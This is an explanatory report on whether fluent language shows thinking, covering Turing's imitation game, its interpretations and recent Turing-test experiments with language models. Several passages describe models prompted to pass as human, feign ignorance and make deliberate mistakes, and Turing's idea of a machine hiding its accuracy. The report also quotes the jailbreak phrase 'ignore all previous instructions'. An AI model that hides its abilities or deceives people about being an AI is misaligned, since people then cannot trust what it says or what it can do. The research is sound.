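# Does fluent language show thinking? The Turing test and the evidence that conversation and reasoning can come apart

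## What would it mean for fluent language to show thinking?

Until recently, only humans could answer questions in connected, sensible sentences, and people usually treat such fluency as a sign of a thinking mind. The British mathematician Alan Turing relied on this habit in 1950 when he proposed what is now called the Turing test, a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write fluently on almost any subject. This has given practical importance to an old philosophical question, whether fluent language is a reason to believe that whatever produced it can think.

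One language model was given a school word problem in which Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Asked for the total, it wrote a short, orderly paragraph that calculated 4 x 20 = 80 for Charleston and 2 x 80 = 160 for Toulouse, then concluded, "Together, they have 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 sheep." The correct total is 260, but nothing in the wording reveals the mistake.

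The paragraph comes from an experiment in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), which removed selected components from a model called OLMo-2 7B. The intact model had produced the same text, except that it ended with 260. Unmodified models make similar mistakes. In *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026), which tests models on math word problems in regional forms of Arabic, one model added 175, 140 and 280 and got 695 instead of 595.

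The two sheep paragraphs are equally fluent, so a reader can choose between them only by doing the sum. Fluency here means producing grammatical, coherent and fitting language at conversational speed, whether or not the content is true or well reasoned. Thinking is the capacity to reason, to solve new problems and to model how things are, and the paragraphs differ in it by only one step.

The example shows little more than that the quality of the prose and the quality of the reasoning need separate checks. The altered model's paragraph has the right operations in the right order, and both multiplications are correct. A pupil who handed it in would lose a mark for the addition, but no teacher would conclude that the pupil had not been thinking. Whether any reasoning lies behind the prose is a harder question, and the answer depends on what "thinking" means and on how much people expect fluency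 to prove.

### Three senses of "thinking"

In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking" (quoted in Proudfoot, 2024, *The Turing Test*). Others who argue about machines and thought use the word "thinking" in at least three senses, and an argument that works for one sense can fail for another.

This report is mainly about reasoning and problem solving, and "thinking" refers to these unless qualified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* lists correct reasoning among the central ingredients of thinking well, along with apt concepts and true representation. In the sheep problem, reasoning means seeing that "four times as many" calls for multiplication, keeping the three flocks distinct, and adding them correctly. Reasoning is also practical to test, because an examiner can set a new problem and mark the answer.

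People may also use "thinking" to mean understanding words. Philosophers use the term intentionality, or "aboutness", for the connection between the word "sheep" and sheep, and someone who understands the word grasps that connection. Getting answers right does not obviously require this understanding, since a pocket calculator returns 260 for the same sum and nobody supposes it knows what a sheep is.

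Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of understanding that a model might have. Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing can appear, so that "ewe", "flock" and a description of a woolly animal all lead to the same idea. State-of-the-world understanding links such ideas into facts and keeps track as the facts change. Principled understanding replaces a store of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them, as when a child stops recalling particular sums and learns how to add. This last kind is very close to reasoning, so there is no sharp border between the two senses of "thinking".

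Thinking can also mean conscious thought, the felt experience of turning something over in one's mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about how felt experience relates to aboutness. Those who dismiss a computer's apparent intelligence because it has no feelings seem to hold that nothing can represent the world without feeling something. Descartes, who denied that animals feel because he believed they do not think, apparently held the reverse. Others accept that either could exist without the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly holds that functional capacities such as finding one's way in space, tracking what other people believe and monitoring one's own reasoning can in principle occur without consciousness. If that is right, one can ask whether a fluent machine reasons without settling whether it feels anything. The two questions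 are connected only for philosophers who argue that real thought requires consciousness.

### Guarantee, evidence or nothing

Suppose the sense of "thinking" is fixed. There is still the matter of how strong the link to fluency is meant to be.

One view is that fluency guarantees thinking. Another is that fluency is evidence that makes thinking more probable, though other facts can outweigh it. A third is that fluency shows nothing, so hearing something talk fluently should not make anyone more confident that it thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* draws similar distinctions about success in Turing's test, which some take as a logically sufficient condition for intelligence and others as probabilistic support for it. It also considers an intermediate view, on which success is a "criterion", meaning a sufficient ground unless something else defeats it, and suggests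 that this view may not differ much from the probabilistic one.

A single fluent non-thinker would refute the claim that fluency guarantees thinking, but it would do little to weaken the claim that fluency is evidence of thinking. A pregnancy test that has once given a positive result to someone who was not pregnant is not infallible, but doctors will go on using it, because the value of a positive result depends on how often such errors happen. To show that the test is worthless, a critic would need to show that it comes out positive as often for people who are not pregnant as for people who are. Similarly, anyone who claims that fluency shows nothing must argue that things that do not think are about as likely to produce fluent language as things that do, and one example cannot establish that.

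Whether an imaginary counterexample matters also depends on the kind of guarantee being claimed. If fluent language is supposed to guarantee thinking as a matter of logic, a coherent description of a fluent talker that doesn't think is enough to refute the claim. If the guarantee is supposed to rest on the laws of nature, the talker must also be physically possible. Philosophers have invented several non-thinking talkers, and some of them would be too large to fit in the universe. Those examples count against the logical guarantee but may not count against the physical one.

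Separating these claims makes some apparent contradictions easier to resolve. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2008) starts from two attitudes that both seem well founded. Philosophers commonly regard the Turing test as hopeless as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet if a machine really passed a full version of it, refusing to call the machine intelligent would seem merely stubborn. A person can consistently hold both attitudes by denying that passing logically guarantees intelligence while treating a full pass as very strong evidence of it.

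*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy as the belief that an entity that is good at language must also be good at thinking. This formulation rejects only the guarantee, so someone can agree with it completely and still take fluency as some evidence of thought. Anna Ivanova, one of the paper's two lead authors, says in the McGovern Institute's *Researchers reveal roadmap for AI innovation in brain and language learning* that the inference is a heuristic people developed by dealing with other people, and that in some respects it no longer works. That seems fair, since the heuristic worked well while almost everything that talked also thought, and its reliability now depends on what else can talk.

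None of these claims applies to those who lack fluency. A person can think well but speak badly or not at all. Proudfoot notes that Turing treated success in his game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might play the game poorly.

The answer can also depend on what "thinking" means. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against treating fluent style as evidence of beliefs, desires or moral standing. But he credits current models with a good deal of functional understanding, meaning the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, and recommends judging it by what the models can reliably do.

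### Formal and functional competence

"Good at language" can refer to several abilities, and much of the argument about language models depends on which one is meant. Mahowald and colleagues divide these abilities into two kinds. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language: which strings of sounds could be words, how words take endings, what they mean and how they combine into sentences. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on abilities that are not specific to language, and they discuss four of them. The examples below come from their paper, except for the sentence about the jug.

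| Competence | Area | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Grammar | "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep." | Matching the verb to "dogs", although "bedroom" is nearer |
| Formal | Word meaning | "She filled the jug with milk." | Knowing that one fills a container and pours a liquid, so that "she filled milk into the jug" is wrong |
| Functional | Formal reasoning | "You're 15, you can't go to a bar." | Applying a general rule to a particular person |
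| Functional | World knowledge | "Not all birds can fly." | Knowing some facts about birds |
| Functional | Situation tracking | "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." | Noticing that the second sentence has no dog to describe |
| Functional | Social reasoning | "Water!" | Working out whether the speaker is dying of thirst, pointing out a hidden stream or calling a waiter |

Despite its name, "formal reasoning", which includes logic and mathematics, belongs to functional competence, because people can reason without using language. The wrong total in the sheep paragraph is therefore an error in functional competence, even though the paragraph is faultless in formal competence.

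The line between formal and functional competence is blurred in places. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and phrases as formal, but general knowledge about the things those words refer to as functional. Knowing that "pumpkin" is a noun for a kind of vegetable is formal, while knowing what colour pumpkins usually are is functional, and it is easy to think of cases in between. They also allow that pragmatics, working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, can be either, depending on the type of inference. They draw the line where they do mainly because, on their reading of the evidence, the human brain uses different mechanisms for the two. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that the distinction needs more justification. It argues that even if adults use separate mechanisms, it does not follow that language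 and thought develop separately in children.

Neither competence exactly matches fluency or thinking. Fluency requires coherence as well as grammar, and coherence requires some situation tracking. Each of the two sentences about Arthur is grammatical, but a listener would not consider someone who talked like that for long fluent. So a fluent talker needs at least a little functional competence, or something that does the same job. Thinking extends beyond functional linguistic competence, since a chess player can think for an hour without a word.

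The distinction is useful even though its boundaries are not sharp, because it replaces one large question with several smaller ones. Critics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they combine word forms at random, guided by statistics, without grasping their meaning. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* uses the distinction to avoid a forced choice between parrots that understand nothing and subjects that understand fully. It replaces that choice with two questions, which competences a given system has and whether they are enough for understanding.

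### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network converts each token into a list of numbers, and its layers successively adjust each list according to the surrounding text, so that "bat" can lose its association with animals if "baseball" appeared earlier. Finally, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate rule picks one, either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the weights.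 In its first stage, pretraining, a computer runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Pretraining alone produces a network that continues text, so developers train it further to make a chatbot. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind of output they prefer more likely. Developers of "reasoning" models add training on solving problems, in which the model generates intermediate text before its final answer. Lin stresses that the instruction and feedback stages alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate layer that could be removed. A finished product may also connect the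 model to outside tools such as a search engine or a calculator, so a correct sum in its answer may come from the calculator rather than the model's own arithmetic.

Predicting the next token does not rule out thinking, though some people conclude from it that a language model is "just autocomplete". According to Lin, next-token prediction is an accurate account of the mechanism but a poor account of everything the resulting system can do. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The analogy counters the objection but is not evidence that any particular model reasons. A network that must predict what comes after "20 + 80 + 160 =" can reduce its error by memorising sums that appear often in its training text or by learning a procedure for addition, and the fluent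 sentence around the sum would read the same either way.

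## What did Turing claim about conversation and thinking?

Three centuries before Turing, René Descartes proposed conversation as a way to tell people from machines. In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), he imagined a machine that looked and moved like a human being. He granted that it could utter words, and might ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out in pain when you touch it in another. But he argued that it could never arrange words in different ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can.

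Descartes assumed that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action, so its maker can prepare it for a touch on the arm but not for every remark a person might make. He called reason a "universal instrument" that serves on all occasions, and he thought it practically impossible for a machine to contain enough separate parts to do as well. Because he could see no way to produce open-ended answers without reason, he took them as a mark of it. He did not count speech alone as evidence of reason, observing that magpies and parrots utter words without showing that they think what they are saying.

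The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Descartes should have accepted the Turing test as a good test of his belief that no machine can think. If a machine answered whatever people said to it, he would have to either admit that machines can think or stop treating conversation as a mark of reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests, in his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008), that Turing may have borrowed the idea for the test from Descartes.

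### The imitation game

Turing (1950) begins *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but immediately replaces it with a party game. He argues that if the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" settled the matter, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he calls absurd.

A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. They type their answers so that C can't identify them by voice. The man tries to mislead C. If asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is "shingled" (a short women's cut of the period) and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help C, probably best by telling the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C should ignore the other player, but the man can type the same thing.

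A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman, and he substitutes this for the original question. Later he restates the game with a computer as A and a man as B. Some commentators conclude from the first version that the machine has to pass for a woman. Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, thinks this reading unlikely and treats the man-woman game as the standard for scoring the machine. If men fool interrogators in 30 games out of 100, a machine does well when it fools them about as often. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, prefers the version in which the machine imitates a woman, because both the man and the machine then have to pretend to be something they are not.

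Turing admitted only digital computers to the game. He defended this restriction by pointing out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states. It needs only a new program for each machine it imitates, not a new part for each new action. This removes Descartes's reason for thinking that no machine could converse, though it does not show that anyone can write a program that does.

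Turing also predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program a computer with about a billion binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) to play the game well. After five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly. The machine would therefore win at least three games in ten, whereas one that nobody could tell from a person would win about five. Many later writers have treated these figures as the pass mark, but Proudfoot points out that Turing never fixed a duration or a number of games, and that in 1952 he thought success in an unrestricted game was at least a hundred years away.

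Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his optimism. He wrote that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

### What the sample questions test

Turing gives a short example of how the questioning might go. The questioner asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, and the witness declines, saying, "I never could write poetry." The questioner then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds the witness answers 105621. The questioner then sets a chess problem, and after 15 seconds the witness announces checkmate. Turing does not say whether the witness is a person or a machine, though Copeland reads the exchange as one that a successful machine might produce.

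The correct total is 105721, and the witness's answer is what someone would get by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds. Turing does not comment on the error, so it may be his own slip or a printer's. But it fits a later passage, in which he answers the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. An interrogator might hope to unmask the machine by setting it arithmetic problems and watching for "deadly accuracy". Turing replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately introduce mistakes to confuse the interrogator. The 30-second pause would help too, since an instant answer would be just as revealing.

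The chess answer is right. The questioner has only a king, on its home square. The witness's king stands two squares in front of it and guards the three squares directly ahead of the questioner's king. The witness's rook moves to the questioner's back row, where it attacks the king and the squares on either side, so the king has nowhere to go. To find the move, the witness has to reconstruct the board from notation in which each player counts the rows from their own side.

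A witness could not answer these questions with grammar and manner alone. In Mahowald and colleagues' terms, they test functional competence, since the interrogator uses language to test arithmetic and chess. Turing recommended the question-and-answer method because it lets the interrogator introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". He therefore did not claim that fluent language alone shows thinking. A witness who answered the chess problem with an elegant paragraph on the beauty of the game would be fluent, but would make any competent interrogator suspicious.

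The format also hides what the witness can do. The refusal to write a sonnet is a plausible human reply, but it doesn't show whether the witness could write one. The wrong total might come from a machine that cannot add reliably or from one that added correctly and then disguised the result, and the interrogator sees the same six digits either way. Disguising the result takes some skill, because the program has to choose an error that a person would plausibly make. Turing thought a mechanical fault would probably show up as a poor choice of mistake.

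Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a machine fails to work as designed, from "errors of conclusion", in which it works as designed but still produces a false statement. He saw no reason why a machine couldn't make errors of conclusion. When a language model gets a sum wrong, the hardware has normally worked as it should, so the mistake is an error of conclusion.

### The sonnet and the objection from consciousness

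The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a 1949 lecture that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. He called merely signalling pleasure or grief "an easy contrivance".

Turing replied that, in its most extreme form, this argument means that the only way to be sure something thinks is to be that thing. By the same standard, each person would have grounds to believe only in their own thoughts. Rather than argue about this continually, he wrote, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks."

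Turing then described an oral examination, or viva voce, of a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers, correctly, that it wouldn't scan, because "spring" is a syllable shorter than "summer's". The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then argues that Mr Pickwick, the genial hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds people of Christmas, which is a winter's day, and that he would surely not mind the comparison. The machine says that the examiner cannot be serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one and not a special one like Christmas.

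Teachers use such examinations to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine an "easy contrivance" if it could keep up answers of this quality. That description fits a machine that plays a recording of a sonnet, but a recording would fail at the first follow-up question. This is the strongest part of Turing's reply, because each answer depends on the one before and draws on different knowledge: metre, what people find flattering, a character in a novel, and the difference between a typical case and an exception.

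Turing wrote both sides of the conversation, so it illustrates what would persuade an examiner but is no evidence that a machine could hold such a conversation. His choice between solipsism and the test overlooks that people may believe in other minds partly because other people have bodies and brains like their own, a reason that does not extend to a computer. Turing did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he said the mystery need not be solved before one can answer his question about machines. If the viva succeeds, it supports a claim about understanding and reasoning and leaves open whether the machine feels anything.

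### What passing was supposed to show

Turing called success in the game a "criterion for 'thinking'" but did not explain exactly how the two are connected, and commentators have argued about it ever since.

Many have taken Turing to be defining thinking. The cognitive scientist Robert French, in *The Turing Test: The First 50 Years* (2000), credits him with "an elegant operational definition of thinking". An operational definition gives a term its meaning through a procedure, so on this reading, to think is to pass the test. Some of Turing's language encourages this reading. He wrote that the game's questions "replace" the original question, "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

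The rest of the paper does not fit the reading that Turing was defining thinking as success in the game. He admits that a thinking machine might fail the game, which, as Copeland notes, would make no sense if thinking meant succeeding at it. Turing also says that he cannot completely abandon the original question of whether machines can think, because opinions will differ about whether the game is an appropriate substitute. He would not have needed to leave that open if he were defining the word.

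Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the Turing test*, treats success in the test as inductive evidence. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001) he writes that a machine that passed a rigorous test would give "sufficient good evidence to infer that the machine was intelligent". The judge could still withdraw the verdict if the machine played badly in later games or turned out to work by some trick. The viva supports this reading, because an examiner uses a student's answers as evidence of an understanding that is more than the answers themselves. Turing's remark about meaninglessness is a problem for this reading, because it is hard to gather evidence on a question that has no meaning.

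Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, rejects both views. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* she starts from a report Turing wrote in 1948, which describes an early version of the game restricted to chess. Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" in the report. He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" no less than on what the thing is like, and that we are little tempted to imagine intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour.

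In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot interprets Turing as treating intelligence much as some philosophers treat colour. On their view, being red is, roughly, looking red to normal observers in normal light. Similarly, on her reading of Turing, a computer thinks if, in the actual world and in an unrestricted game, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator. This reading explains why the game includes a hidden rival and deception and is scored by the interrogator's mistakes, features that look odd on the other readings. If Turing had wanted only to measure a machine's abilities, he could have set it a series of tasks.

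Proudfoot's case depends heavily on the 1948 passage, which does not settle the matter. It describes when people *regard* something as intelligent, and they could be wrong. "Temptation to imagine intelligence" even sounds like a warning. Proudfoot considers that interpretation and answers that succeeding in the game means getting the interrogator to imagine intelligence in the machine. The game is scored that way, but a score based on people's impressions may still measure something other than those impressions, as when tasters judge whether milk has gone off.

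Others understand the test as a plea for fair treatment of machines. According to lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), anyone who knows that the other party might be a machine will demand more before calling it intelligent, and the game makes the test fairer by placing the human witness under the same suspicion. Pantsar similarly argues that Turing was mainly concerned about false negatives, in which people refuse to recognise an intelligent machine because it is not made of flesh. Turing's text gives this reading good support. He did not want to penalise a machine for "its inability to shine in beauty competitions", and he had already asked for "fair play for the machines" in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society.

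Even so, the game is not very fair. Turing conceded that the odds may be "weighted too heavily against the machine", since only the machine has to pass for something it is not. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, raises the more basic objection that we accept other people as thinkers on sight, without judging their answers to questions. A machine that has to prove it thinks by its answers is therefore treated differently from people.

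I think Turing most likely hid the witnesses so that they would be treated fairly, but this does not explain what a machine would have proved by succeeding. Moor's reading is the most useful for asking whether fluent machines reason, because it allows for the interrogator to be wrong.

### Dennett's defence and its conditions

If passing the test is evidence of thinking, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the test is to pass without thinking. Dennett's 1985 chapter *Can Machines Think?* argues that this is extremely hard. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986) quotes Dennett's view that Turing meant the game as "a philosophical conversation-stopper", a challenge hard enough to satisfy the sternest sceptic. In Dennett's view, philosophers had instead used it as an excuse to keep haggling over definitions and imaginary counterexamples, such as a machine that looks up every reply in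 a vast table.

Dennett explained the logic of Turing's test with a mock test for great cities. A city qualifies if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain elaborate French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them on an ordinary day almost certainly offers much more, so a visitor can check a few items and infer thousands of others. Dennett thought conversation works the same way. A few unpredictable questions can touch on arithmetic, jokes, other people's motives or how to carry a ladder through a door, and a machine that handles them all is likely to handle many more.

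The inference fails if the city council knows the list in advance, because it could hire an orchestra, borrow a painting and fly in a chef. In a conversation, the judge may ask about anything, so the machine's makers cannot know what to prepare for. Restricting the topic removes that protection, which is why Dennett defended the unrestricted test and complained about the weakened versions he saw everywhere.

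The number of questions matters as well. If a machine can convincingly answer 90% of the questions a judge might ask, and the judge picks questions at random and notices every failure, the machine has a 59% chance of getting through five questions, 12% for twenty, and about 0.5% for fifty. Real judges do not choose at random and they miss things, but the calculation shows how much the test depends on having time for many questions. In Turing's sample dialogue, the pauses before the sum and the checkmate take 45 seconds. A judge who put both questions to both witnesses in turn would spend 90 seconds of a five-minute game waiting.

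Dennett's defence also depends on a judge who wants to find the machine's weaknesses. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, draws on Dennett's later distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". An expert who looks for abilities the program might lack runs a much harder test than an ordinary person who chats with it and notices nothing strange, and the same program may pass the easier test but fail the harder one.

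The test Turing described is closer to friendly than hostile. His forecast concerned an average interrogator, and in 1952 he said that the judges should not be experts about machines. Proudfoot argues that the game even rules out the trick questions computer scientists use to unmask chatbots, such as asking who was defenseless in "John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln because he was defenseless." I doubt that the 1950 paper supports so strict a rule, because its Pickwick question is plainly a trap and its chess problem goes beyond small talk. But the paper doesn't require judges to ask such questions either.

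In a later essay, *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it obvious whether the ball went through when that would otherwise be hard to judge. The comparison works for the score, since anyone can count how often the judges chose wrongly. It works less well for thinking, because a net works the same way whoever is watching, but a good score is much stronger evidence after hours with determined judges than after five minutes with incurious ones. So far, language models have passed mostly in short conversations with ordinary people.

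## Have machines passed the Turing test, and what did it measure?

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. The program searched each message for keywords and applied fixed rules to turn the person's own words into a reply. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If someone typed "I am very unhappy these days", the program could replace "I am" with "How long have you been" and return a sensible question, although it contained no information about what unhappiness is. When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on."

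The psychotherapist was a clever choice of character because a therapist can answer almost anything with another question and needs to know very little about the world. Some users came to believe that the program understood them and asked for time alone with it. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a talk by the computer scientist Alan Kay, who knew Weizenbaum and recalled Weizenbaum's shock that a short exposure to so simple a program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Crediting a simple program with understanding because of how it talks is now called the ELIZA effect.

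However, ELIZA's users were not playing Turing's game. Nobody had asked them to identify a machine, and they had no human witness to compare ELIZA with. People who are looking for a machine might be much harder to fool.

### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

From 1991 to 2019, the businessman Hugh Loebner funded an annual contest in which judges chatted with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. A program could win a silver medal and $25,000 by fooling half the judges in a three-party text conversation, or a gold medal and $100,000 by passing a version that required a robot body. The organisers tried conversations of 5 to 25 minutes, but no program won silver or gold. One of the contest's hosts told Biever (2023), for *The Easy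 Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail*, that it stopped because Loebner had died and the money had run out.

A chatbot called Eugene Goostman attracted far more publicity in 2014, at an event marking sixty years since Turing's death. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and persuaded about a third of the judges that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. They took their pass mark from Turing's forecast that a machine would fool its interrogator in three games out of ten. Temtsin and colleagues object that the organisers mistook a prediction for a rule.

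They also suspect that the character made the judges more tolerant. A boy writing in a foreign language has an excuse for bad grammar and for not knowing things. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had used a similar device in the 1970s with PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, so that a judge could attribute its evasions to the illness instead of recognizing a program.

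### Language models in the three-party test

Language models have done much better. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first tried a two-party version, in which a judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is a person. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games and its successor GPT-4o in 77%. The three-party version should be harder for a machine, because the judge can compare it with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. Jones and Bergen released results from that version as a preprint in 2025 and published them in full in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

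The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side and could write up to 300 characters at a time. After five minutes at most, the judge chose the witness who seemed human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. A typical conversation contained eight messages, so each witness answered about four.

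The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, and a reconstruction of ELIZA. Jones and Bergen told all the language models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human, and gave them recent news and other facts that a participant would know. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and Llama a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The 1,023 games produced these win rates, where 50% is chance:

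| Machine | Student judges | Prolific judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges identified GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human, instead of the real person, almost three-quarters of the time. They chose Llama with the same persona about as often as the people it was compared with, though Prolific judges chose it more often than students did.

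A win rate near 50% is ambiguous on its own, because judges who guessed at random would produce it for any machine. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. The judges picked the human over ELIZA in 77% of games, so most of them were paying attention and could recognise a poor imitation. Random guessing also cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. Jones and Bergen argue that it still passed even though it needed instructions, since every program needs some, including ELIZA. That is a fair defense of the claim that a machine passed. But the persona doubled the win rate without changing the model's weights. A few paragraphs about slang and shyness are unlikely to have made the model twice as good at reasoning, so most of the increase came from something else.

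Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games of exactly 15 minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. In 396 games with 205 Prolific participants, GPT-5 with the persona won 59%, Llama with the persona won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. The typical conversation had 22 messages, so judges asked each witness about eleven questions instead of four, which made the test harder. Llama's win rate with Prolific judges fell from 65% to 56%. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, but a drop of that size could also be chance.

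### How the judges decided

Turing's sample questions included an addition and a chess problem. Few of Jones and Bergen's judges asked such questions. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking about a witness's job or day, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and asked about knowledge or reasoning, including current events, in only 12%.

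The judges' reasons for their verdicts followed the same pattern. Style was the most common reason, at 27%, and included typos and "humanly" turns of phrase. Another 23% of reasons concerned the flow of the conversation, such as whether a witness kept avoiding questions. Many judges reported only a gut feeling, and knowledge or reasoning came up much less often. Style also influenced people in *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind study in which participants guessed whether a person or a language model had written justifications for moral and other choices. They were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and response length, typos and first-person pronouns affected their guesses.

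Judges in Jones and Bergen's games often asked about the weather or human experiences, but these questions were among the least useful, perhaps because the models' training text is full of descriptions of both. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model disregard its instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been more skilful anyway.

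A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable reasons for judging it human. As one judge wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Turing suggested that a machine could make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, but a machine now has to do this in almost every subject. Jones and Bergen instructed the winning persona not to show wide knowledge, and Temtsin and colleagues quote a prompt from the earlier two-party study that told the model, "You're pretty bad at math". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, rather than by showing the mathematical and logical skills he thinks Turing had in mind.

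Some judges even picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or because, as one put it, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Several expected a modern chatbot to be politer and more helpful. The ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding, therefore doesn't explain every judge's mistake.

Jones and Bergen deny that such tricks can explain the whole result. They argue that a machine in a three-party game has to seem more human than a real person, so superficial touches alone could not make it win, though superficial faults could make it lose. This argument is unconvincing, because a judge with little to go on except style will choose the witness whose style seems more human, whether or not that witness is better at anything else. The human witnesses were not coached in how to seem human, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have matched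 GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

### Tests without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues argue that none of these experiments followed Turing's instructions, because all of them limited the time and none compared the machine's results with those of a man imitating a woman. They therefore ran both the game with a machine and the game with a man imitating a woman, without a time limit, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each produced 37 usable games. They excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the game with the machine, following Turing's remark that the judges should not be experts.

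GPT-4-Turbo failed the test badly. To pass, it had to fool the judges about as often as the men did in the other game. The men fooled them in 21 of 37 games (57%), and GPT-4-Turbo fooled them in one of 37.

Temtsin and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that short time limits may explain why other experiments found that models passed. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and half of the games with the machine ended within about 12 minutes. Jones and Bergen allowed more time than that, 15 minutes, and GPT-5 and Llama still won more than half of their games.

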